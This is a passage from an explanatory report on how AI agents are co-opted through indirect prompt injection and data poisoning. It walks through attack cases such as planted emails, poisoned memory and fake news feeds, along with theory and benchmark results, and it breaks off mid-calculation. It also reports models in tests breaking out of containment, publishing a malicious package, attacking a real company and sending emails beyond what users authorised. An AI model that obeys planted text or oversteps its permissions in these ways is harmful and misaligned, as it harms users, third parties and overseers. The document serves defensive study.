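# Turning Benign AI Agents into Attack Tools through Prompt Injection and Data Poisoning

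## How an attacker can use someone else's AI agent

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that uses tools to carry out a task. It may run code, send messages, edit files or place orders. People give agents authority, such as access to a mailbox, a company's code or a brokerage account, and agents use it after reading a lot of text that other people wrote. An attacker who can write some of that text can sometimes make the agent serve their own purpose. The agent is then co-opted, meaning it works for the attacker while its user and its operator still believe it works for them. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into the computer the agent runs on. An agent's attack surface, the security term for all the points through which an attacker can influence a system, includes more or less everything the agent reads.

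### The working loop

An agent works through a user's task in a loop. Software around the model first assembles the context, the text the model will read, from the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and any material already at hand. The model reads the context, reasons in writing about what to do next, and produces a tool call, a short structured request to fetch a page or send a message. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the context. The model reads the result and chooses the next step, and the loop repeats until the task is done. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that leak data, traces this design through a range of commercial and open-source systems.

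When an agent retrieves a web page, an email or a bug report, the text enters the same context as the user's request, and the model has only a limited ability to treat the request as a command and the retrieved text as information. Lan and colleagues call this "context flattening". Outside text can also enter without anyone asking for it, because many assistants automatically fetch a preview of any link that comes up in conversation, including a title and description that the user never sees.

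In their experiment, the user always sent the same harmless request to summarise a page, and the attacker controlled only that page. The agent sent private data from its context to the attacker's server in about 89% of 480 runs, and in 95% of those cases a check of its final answer found nothing wrong. The conditions favoured the attacker: the model was small, the secrets were in plain view and nothing cleaned the page's text. The 89% rate is therefore no guide to how often such an attack would succeed against commercial products. But the damage happened where it typically does, in a tool call midway through the agent's loop, and the user still saw a good summary at the end.

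### The confused deputy

The weakness is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, and anyone who used it could name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system checked that the compiler could write to that file and allowed it, so the output overwrote the billing records.

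The user had no right to alter the billing file, but the compiler did, and it altered the file at the user's request. Hardy explained that the compiler "serves two masters", carries some authority from each, and has no way to keep the two apart. Security engineers took the term "confused deputy" from this story to mean a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user who wanted output in a particular file would have to give the compiler a token for that file, and nobody outside the billing department would have had one for the billing file.

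A co-opted agent fits the description well. The user and the operator give it authority, but a stranger's text directs how it uses that authority. Lan and colleagues point to one difference. The compiler did not distinguish which party it was acting for, whereas an agent can mistake what that party wants, because it cannot reliably tell a request to fetch a page from an instruction written on that page.

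That difference limits where the old remedy works. The security firm Quarkslab built a mock medical assistant with a tool that fetched any patient's history by number. A standing instruction to use only the logged-in patient's records stopped a direct request for someone else's file, but a web page with hidden instructions bypassed it. Quarkslab then made the tool itself compare the patient number with the login, and the attack failed even under the weaker of the firm's two standing instructions. The firm concludes that the confused deputy is an authorisation problem, not an AI problem. That seems right for medical records, because the agent was doing something its user had no right to do. A mailbox is harder to protect this way because the user is entitled to write to strangers, so a permission check on the sending tool would also let the attacker's message through.

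### From web crawlers to agents

*Against the System* (Zalewski, 2001), an article in the hacker magazine *Phrack*, describes a similar experiment on web crawlers, the programs that read the web for search engines. Zalewski published a short page of links whose addresses had the form of attacks on web servers. Over the following weeks, crawlers from AltaVista, Lycos and dozens of other services found the page and later requested the links, sending attack-like requests from the search companies' own machines to a test server. Some crawlers skipped scripts or unusual ports, but most of the powerful ones did not. No server was compromised, since the vulnerabilities were hypothetical. Zalewski worried that blame would be hard to assign, because the crawler's owner meant no harm, the page's author was hard to trace, and many crawlers kept no record of where they had found an address.

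Those crawlers could only request pages and didn't understand what they read. By 2023, companies were connecting language models to search engines and email, and *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named the new version of the problem indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. It is *indirect* when the attacker places that text in material the agent reads during its work, so the user never types it.

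Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4, with tools for search, email, an address book and a simple memory, and also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Text planted on a web page made Bing Chat persuade a user to reveal their real name in conversation. An email made the mock assistant send the same injection to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would. The planted text often stated only a goal, and the model worked out how to persuade the user. Bing Chat also accepted material from a web page that it blocked when a user typed it. The injection against Copilot worked in small examples but was much less effective in larger programs. These demonstrations are good evidence that the attack was possible, but they give little indication of how often it would work.

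In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) consider a world in which agents mostly interact with other agents, so hostile text may come from another model. They describe agents as "vulnerable extensions of their principals", the people or organisations the agents act for. In one experiment, they trained a small model on 120 invented documents that mentioned prompt injection, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. The model tried to manipulate the score in 4% of cases when it was led to expect another model as the judge, but never when it expected a human. A follow-up agenda, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025), argues that agents which are safe individually can form an unsafe system together. It is explicitly a forecast, about threats that few people have yet seen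 in practice.

### Who is involved, and who gets hurt

An attack of this kind involves up to six parties: the user, who sets the task; the operator, who runs the agent and decides which tools it has; the agent itself; the outside source it reads, such as a website, an inbox or a news feed; the attacker, who writes something into that source; and the victim. One person can have several of these roles. For example, a programmer who runs an agent on a laptop is both user and operator. The owner of the outside source is often as innocent as the user.

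The victim is often the user, whose data is leaked or money stolen, but the harm can also be much less obvious. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied a seller who controls only the text attached to its own product and knows nothing about the customer. The seller uses that text to instruct the customer's agent, which does know the customer, to use that knowledge to promote the product. Every fact in the agent's pitch could be true, and the customer still made the final choice. With GPT-5 as the agent, the share of customers who approved the seller's product rose by 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments. Other language models played the customers, so the effect on real shoppers is unknown.

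In other cases the attack harms the operator, as when an agent that answers the public gives away the operator's records. It can also harm people who have never dealt with the agent, like the owners of the servers in Zalewski's scheme. A flaw in an agent that sorted bug reports exposed publishing credentials for the programming tool Cline, and an outsider used them to release an unauthorised version. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), people who installed the tool ended up with software they had not asked for.

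### Four routes in

An attacker can inject instructions into text that an agent reads. For example, when a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, one message may contain an instruction to forward the others elsewhere. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the agent will look, and an email address may be enough. The effect lasts as long as the text stays in the agent's context. Greshake and colleagues found that in most cases the model followed the injected instructions for the rest of the conversation. A new conversation starts without them, but a page that contains an injection can also affect the next agent that reads it.

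**False facts.** In information injection, the attacker plants a falsehood, with no instructions in it, in a source the agent treats as evidence. For example, an agent managing a saver's shares might sell them after reading a fabricated post about a chief executive's arrest. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) assume the attacker has only a public account on a platform such as X. They stress that the deceived agent breaks none of its own rules, since its job is to act on news. The term "confused deputy" fits this case poorly because the agent is still acting for its rightful user, but on false information. The falsehood works until it drops out of the feed or someone corrects it, but neither reverses a completed trade.

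An attacker can poison the documents or memory that an agent relies on. For example, someone might change a supplier's bank details in the shared handbook an office agent uses to answer questions. This normally requires write access to the document store, which is harder to get than the ability to post in public, and the effect lasts until someone finds the bad entry. Poisoning memory can be easier because the agent may write the entry itself. In one demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, an attacker with no access to the assistant's memory used an injection to make it save part of the attack in its own notes. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation, and the saved text then affected it again.

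**Poisoned training data.** An attacker can publish programming tutorials that teach an unsafe way to store passwords. If a developer collects them with the rest of the web to train a model, the model may later suggest the same method to its users. The attacker has to get the material into the training set and then wait. Deleting the tutorials afterwards doesn't change what the model has learned, and every copy of the model will have learned it too, though later training may weaken it. The attacker may also try to create a backdoor, which is trained-in behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears.

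The third and fourth routes count as data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a system learns from or consults to change its later behaviour. The routes can overlap, since a poisoned handbook can contain either an instruction or a false fact, and one attack can use several routes in turn.

### Two things that look similar

Criminals also run agents of their own. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack orchestrated predominantly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations in which attackers used Claude themselves, for purposes including fraud and surveillance. In those cases, the company can look for the malicious customer and close the account. When an attacker has co-opted someone else's agent, closing the account would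 punish its owner, who is one of the victims.

Agents can also do serious harm without an attacker. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library where programmers get most add-on code for Python, and 15 systems installed it. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. Anthropic blames biased reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that they were on the real internet, and recklessness in pursuing the assigned task.

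To the owner of a system that installed the package, this would have looked much like the work of a co-opted agent. But it needs a different remedy, because nobody had planted text to steer these models and a filter for planted text would have found nothing. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

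### Counting successes

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. What the rate measures depends largely on how a study defines "goal" and "attempt".

Studies differ in what they count as a successful attack. Wang and Saxena count any change in the action or quantity of the agent's trade, even if the attacker would have preferred a different change. Wang, Wang and colleagues count only a customer's explicit approval, so an attack that produces the sales pitch still fails if the customer turns it down. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of one defence, keeps a strict count, which requires a transfer to reach the right account, and a relaxed count, which includes botched attempts. It also shows that a success rate of zero does not necessarily mean an agent resists attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of zero under its default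 instructions, but the researchers found in the logs that it often put off financial actions when details were incomplete, so they told it to act without asking for clarification. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) scores the user's task and the attack separately, so it can record cases where both succeed.

The measured success rate of an attack depends on who or what judges each run. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two judges to the same 14,560 runs of an agent system. Their rates were close for full successes (5.6% and 5.3%) but further apart when partial successes were included (7.6% and 12.6%). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's errors can make two equally vulnerable systems appear different. In its example, attacks succeed half the time against both systems and the judge is correct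 on 80% of the outputs from each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

The number of tries matters most. Chouldechova and colleagues write about jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks on agents too. If each try works with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. They found a published comparison that gave one method a single try per goal and the other the best of 392. With 392 tries, a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

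*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested agents on web content. Fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model. Adaptive attacks, which adjust to the particular defence they face, succeeded on 31% to 95% when they had up to 64 tries per task and could revise the text in response to the agent. Repeated tries alone do not explain the higher success rates. Against GPT-5.5, the fixed text worked 0.49% of the time. By the formula above, 64 independent repeats at that average rate could succeed on at most about 27% of tasks, but the adaptive attack succeeded on 65%.

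*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to state what they count as success, and whether a percentage is a share of single answers or of requests that succeeded at least once in several tries. Many papers leave this unclear. The safest comparisons are between rates from the same experiment, with the same judge and the same number of tries.

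## Theoretical reasons why agents can be misled by what they read

There are two separate reasons to expect that an agent can be misled by what it reads. First, a language model receives commands and information in a single sequence of text and has to work out which is which. Second, a false report can match a true one word for word, which is a problem for any reader, human or machine. People often call both problems prompt injection, but they need different remedies.

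### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. It repeatedly predicts the next token until it has produced an answer or a tool call. An agent's whole context, from the user's request to a stranger's email, is one such sequence, with markers to label where each part came from. Nothing in this process prevents the model from acting on a sentence in the email. Developers train the model to put the user's instructions first, so how well it separates them from instructions in the email depends on that training.

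Databases once had a problem that looks the same. Many websites built commands in SQL, a database language, by pasting a visitor's text into a template. If the visitor typed a fragment of SQL, the database could run it as part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this "SQL injection". The program sends the command with gaps in it and passes the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database then treats that text only as a value, such as a name to search for.

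David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. An engineer who accepts the comparison will expect an equivalent of the parameterised query, but current models have none, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it, the model processes the request and the hidden instruction through the same prediction. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises engineers to design systems on the assumption that it will be confused. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

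### A measure of separation

How badly do models mix up the two? Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a definition. Treat a model *g* as having one slot for instructions, *s*, and one for data, *d*. Take a probe *x*, a short request that has nothing to do with the task, and put it in each slot in turn. The separation score is

sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

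where *D* measures how much the model's range of likely outputs differs between the two placements, and E is the average over many tasks, data and probes. A model that simply glued its two inputs together would give the same outputs either way and score zero.

Nobody can calculate exactly how well a real model separates instructions from data, because there are far too many possible outputs. A practical score therefore relies on "witness" words, which show whether the model answered a probe question placed in its input. In one test, the task is to judge whether a passage about a failed product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" will almost certainly appear if the model answers the probe and almost certainly won't if it treats the probe as text to judge. Of the probes that a model answers in the instruction slot, the score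 is the share that it leaves unanswered in the data slot. If a model answers 80 probes as instructions and still answers 60 of those as data, it scores 20/80, or 25%.

Nine models scored between 13% and 73% on 9,160 such items, none of which was an attack. More capable models did no better. GPT-4 scored 21% and the older GPT-3.5 scored 57%, perhaps because a stronger model can manage both tasks at once. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95%, although GPT-4 had also helped to write the test. Further training raised the average score of the seven open models from 38% to 96%, but the share of probes they answered when they were supposed to fell from 68% to 50%. All these models are now old, so the scores are out of date, but the definition is still useful because it treats separation as a matter of degree.

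Putting instructions and data in a single undifferentiated sequence is also a design choice. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a word normally gets the same embedding in a command as in an email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotated the embeddings of all data tokens, so that each word had one embedding as an instruction and another as data. Separation scores rose by 12 to 44 percentage points, and injections succeeded less often but still sometimes worked. The rotation marks which tokens are data from the start, but the model still has to learn how to use that information.

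### What the single-sequence argument proves

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned the argument into a theorem. They want a model's decisions to refuse, call a tool or write to memory to depend only on what untrusted text means, and never on how someone has phrased or encoded it. Their proof has three steps:

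1. Instructions and data share much of their vocabulary. Across three tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of operators' instructions also appeared in ordinary user messages. A shared token has the same embedding in both places, so the embedding can't reveal its source.
2. Untrusted text feeds into the computation behind each decision, as it must if the model is to use that text at all.
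3. Training covers a finite number of phrasings, while the same meaning has an endless supply of them.

They conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee the property.

The third step shows that good behaviour on the phrasings used in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour on others, but it doesn't identify a phrasing that fails. Similarly, no finite list of sums could prove that a pocket calculator will always add correctly, yet calculators do add correctly. In the researchers' own small test, two models refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques, though the injected text changed how they worded their answers.

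The proof also assumes that an attacker can copy the markers between messages. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that modern systems reserve special tokens for these markers, which text from a web page can never produce. A very small network could find the source of any passage by looking back to the last genuine marker and reading the label next to it. Models therefore receive the information they need to identify the source, and their failure to do so is not logically inevitable.

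Current models don't reliably use a message's true label to tell who is speaking. In ordinary training data, the style and layout of a message nearly always agree with its label, so a model that relies on style and layout does just as well as one that relies on the label. When Edelman and colleagues made these cues disagree, Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out a task planted in a tool's output 72.5% of the time, and every other model they tested did so more than 95% of the time. The planted tasks were ordinary requests, so this measures confusion about who is speaking more than willingness to do harm. The attacker could also insert characters that some real tools would filter out. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, likewise found that models judge who is speaking more by how a passage sounds than by its label. Training may not fix this cleanly, because in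 a simplified model that Edelman and colleagues built, training against one misleading cue increased reliance on another.

### When a true report and a false one are identical

Suppose a company's agent handles travel refunds. Someone emails it to request a refund and writes that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and its text would be the same whether the approval was real or made up.

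*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) uses a similar email and gives a short proof that an agent cannot reliably handle both honest and fraudulent claims when they look the same to it. Let *o* stand for everything the agent can observe when it decides, including its memory and the results of any checks. If *o* is the same in both cases, the agent must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both, however intelligent it is. Its chance of wrongly paying the fraudulent claim is *p*, and its chance of wrongly refusing the honest one is 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more, and an agent that never pays the fraudulent claim never pays the honest one either.

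If 10 of 1,000 such emails are fraudulent, an agent that pays them all loses ten refunds to fraud, and one that refuses them all turns away 990 honest employees. An agent that decides by coin toss would, on average, pay five fraudulent claims and refuse 495 honest ones. Knowing that fraud is rare helps the company decide which mistake does less harm, but it doesn't help the agent identify the ten fraudulent emails. If the agent can look up the approval in a record that the sender can't alter, honest and fraudulent requests no longer look the same to it, and the proof no longer applies.

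Real frauds usually differ slightly from honest cases. The total variation distance (TV) measures this difference, from 0 when honest and fraudulent cases produce the same observations equally often to 1 when their observations never overlap. The lowest possible sum of the two error rates is 1 − TV. Pant and colleagues use the same quantity when they ask whether a passage comes from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely, even the best possible guesser is wrong at a rate of ½(1 − TV). Attackers lower TV by imitating honest cases, and defenders can raise it by checking records and signatures or making phone calls. A signature proves who made a claim, but not that the claim is true. An agent that trades on news of a chief executive's arrest may have nothing to check the report against before the price moves.

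Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that indistinguishable cases need not exist in every deployment. They expect them to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible but is a forecast. They also tested two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's filter for detecting injections, on pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair claimed an authorisation that the user had never given. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the paired emails apart, where guessing scores 0.5. The filters were given only the email, but whether the claim was true depended on what the user had said.

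Perfectly separating instructions from data would not have protected the refund agent, because the email that misled it contained no instructions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), which proposes a design for restricting untrusted text, explicitly leaves false inputs out of scope. Conversely, a reliable record of approvals would not stop an agent from obeying an email that tells it to forward the inbox.

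### What a misled agent can still do

Both arguments are about what the agent decides, not what the surrounding system allows it to do. An agent that reads strangers' emails but has no way to send anything can't forward the inbox, even if an email misleads it. Similarly, the system could limit the refund agent to paying the bank account already on file, up to a fixed amount. An employee might still get an undeserved refund, but an outsider couldn't redirect the money.

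*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) generalises this, arguing that engineers should treat the model as untrusted and have ordinary software check each action against a written policy before it happens. Pant and colleagues exclude such systems from their theorem. David C passes on a simple version of the rule, in which a model that reads someone's text drops to that person's privilege level.

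Restricting how an agent uses what it reads makes it less useful. A programming agent often has to follow instructions it finds, such as those in a service's documentation, and a refund agent that ignores every claim in an email will ignore real approvals too. Someone also has to write a precise policy for a task the user described loosely, and researchers don't yet know how to do that reliably.

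### People are deceived too

OpenAI compares prompt injection to the online scams that target people, and society puts up with those. The comparison is fair for identical reports, because a clerk who received the same email as the agent and had no way to check it would face the same two error rates. Companies deal with this by requiring an outside check, such as a second signature or a call to a known number.

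Mistakes spread faster with agents than with clerks. In a talk reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), the security researcher Ariel Fogel said that attacks on agents can unfold in minutes or hours and that monitoring has to keep pace. Safeguards built for human operators can also backfire. In some attacks, a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because the agent already had permission to run what the attack needed.

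One planted page can also reach every agent that visits it. A trick that fools one clerk may fail on the next, but thousands of customers may run the same model, so an attacker can practise on a copy and find a trick that may work on many of them. Different models also share weaknesses. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the most effective deceptive emails written against Claude Sonnet 4.6, unchanged, on other models. The emails worked 63% of the time on GPT-5.4, 89% on GPT-5.2 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro. Identical copies also help defenders, because a developer can update a model once for everybody, whereas a company has to train each clerk. The Decoder argues from this difference that OpenAI's comparison shifts responsibility onto users for a flaw that only the developer can fix.

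### Is the weakness inherent?

David C and Fogel both attribute the problem to how current models work, and OpenAI partly agrees. In December 2025, Fortune quoted the company as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But OpenAI also expects that finding and fixing attacks quickly can "materially reduce real-world risk over time", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a low failure rate is good enough. A defence that fails once in 100,000 tries would be excellent against accidents, but an attacker can keep trying.

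Some evidence suggests that training can help models resist injections. *IH-Challenge* (2026) presents a dataset that teaches models to rank instructions by their source. A version of GPT-5-Mini trained on it resisted injections better than the original and reached the ceiling of an internal test. However, that test used a fixed set of attacks, and adaptive attacks can succeed far more often. Training can also make a model more likely to exceed what the user has authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injections. When users had authorised only reading tasks, SecAlign still sent emails in 85% to 88% of cases, compared with 50% to 54% for the original Llama. Its training may have covered familiar patterns of attack without teaching it to work out what the user had authorised.

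The single-sequence weakness seems to come from present models and how developers train them, so better designs could change it. The limit on identical reports is more plausibly inherent, because it applies to any agent that acts on claims it can't check.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further on the first point. Drawing on a long record of broken defences, it conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade any separation that depends on the model, and it proposes enforcing limits outside the model. But capable agents may break those limits too. During internal tests at OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off and no outside attacker directing them, agents used a shared service for downloading software to get around network restrictions, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper attributes this to badly built containment, since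 the shared service could make requests that the agents themselves could not. That seems right, but engineers would still have to find every such indirect route before an agent does.

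## Controlled tests of prompt injection

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often agents obey instructions planted by an attacker, which theory alone cannot predict. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks. Researchers plant an attack in the tasks, run an agent on them, and check what it did. The mailboxes and bank accounts are simulated, so nobody loses anything when an attack works.

### How a benchmark works

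*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early benchmark, has four simulated environments: an office with email, a calendar and shared files; a team chat; a travel agency; and an online bank. Each environment has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are possible attacker goals, such as a transfer to the attacker's account. It also has marked places where an outsider's text could plausibly appear, such as the body of an email. The office has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 pairs, and the four environments together have 629.

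In one such pair, the user asks how many appointments they have on a certain day, and the attacker wants a security code from the user's inbox. The benchmark's software fills the office with harmless data, puts the attacker's text somewhere in it, for example in an appointment's description, and gives the agent the user's question. The agent has to open the calendar to answer, so it reads the attacker's text. It may answer the question and ignore the rest, send the code and then answer the question, or get confused and do neither. When it stops, ordinary code compares the office before and after. One check tests whether the agent answered correctly, and another tests whether it emailed the code to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

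These checks produce three scores:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task despite an attack, with no harmful side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of cases in which the attacker gets what they wanted.

The scores have to be separate because an agent that refused to open anything would be perfectly secure and also useless.

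In 2024, even the best models completed less than 66% of the user tasks when there was no attack. A generic injection succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and adding a filter to detect injections cut that to 8%. The attack rarely worked when the goal was obviously sensitive, like the security code above. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is because weaker models often accepted the attacker's task but failed to complete it.

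A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model is incompetent. AgentDojo lets researchers check for this by giving the agent the attacker's task as if it were an ordinary user request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes. If the agent can't send money even when its user asks, its failure to send money for an attacker is weak evidence that it is secure.

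### People as attackers

A person who keeps trying is a harder test for an agent than one generic message. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition held in March and April 2025. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran it with government and industry sponsors. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts got an agent to break its rules. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of misbehaviour the organisers had chosen.

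In many of these attacks, the participant typed directly to the agent as a customer would. Others were indirect, using planted material such as a log entry. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. When the goal was a forbidden action rather than a forbidden statement or leak, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose where to use each method, so the scenarios they picked may explain part of the difference.

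Overall, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The paper's own overall figure is 12.7% because it is based on user sessions rather than attempts.

Gray Swan's researchers then kept 4,700 of the best attacks as a benchmark and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models. However, the researchers had picked these attacks for quality, and each had already worked on at least one model.

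A 2026 successor, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues), focused on indirect injection and tested 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. It also made the attacker's task harder, because in most scenarios the agent had to take the harmful action and then give the user a final answer with no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a marketing message gets the assistant to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks ordinary, so the user misses the deadline.

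The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and about 13% of the 67,634 attacks they submitted succeeded. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

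Overall, about 3.2% of attempts succeeded, close to the 3.4% of the year before. The scenarios, the models and the definition of success had all changed, so the similar rates don't show a lack of progress.

### Results for recent models

Developers now publish results of this kind in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, compared with 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so Astra may have been trained on similar attacks. The card also includes a test using 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan collected in its 2026 competitions.

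Anthropic publishes similar figures for its Claude models, and several outlets have summarised them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) covered Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model from June, and the news site VentureBeat covered Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Many of Anthropic's tests use an adaptive attacker. According to the reference page *Gray Swan*, the company's attack tool, Shade, had up to 200 attempts in coding tests of another Claude model, Mythos Preview.

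| Model | Setting | Attacker | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal tests | Automated | Average per attempt | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan: coding, tools and computer use | Fixed set of attacks | Up to 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan: general test | Fixed set of attacks | Up to 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding | Adaptive | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
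| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | Adaptive | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Adaptive | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Adaptive | Up to 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Adaptive | Up to 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |

Within 15 attempts, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. They succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Newer models resist known attacks much better, but they may not resist new ones equally well. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that succeeded against their models so that they can improve the models, and later attacks of the same type may resemble the ones it shared.

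Comparing the two companies is riskier. Both figures seem to come from the same family of tests, but OpenAI ran a version of Astra with its safeguards switched on, and a different set-up could change either number. Even Claude's coding results are hard to compare with each other. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0%, while the later Opus 4.8 had 2.09% in the test that gave Fable 5 and Mythos 5 their 0.41%. Opus 4.8 may have been worse, or the attacker may have improved, and figures from two system cards aren't enough to tell which.

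Not everyone uses a developer's best model. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family. If both models faced the same test, Sol let through about 2.9% of indirect attacks, nearly 14 times Astra's share.

The most relevant outside test of Google's Gemini 4 is *FrontierBreach*, by the security firm PromptArmor. It gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds and recommending a trading strategy, and uses attacks based on ones PromptArmor has found in the real world. PromptArmor says this is the only known benchmark in which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm has an interest in finding that the strongest models are vulnerable, but if its claim is true, Carbon's perfect scores on other benchmarks depended on what those benchmarks included.

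### One target and many attempts

An attacker who wants a particular company's email assistant to forward a particular contract can send more messages if the first fails. The company's risk is therefore the chance that at least one of them works.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* has measurements that show how this chance grows. On a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the expected figures would be

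- after 10 attempts: 1 − 0.953^10 ≈ 38%
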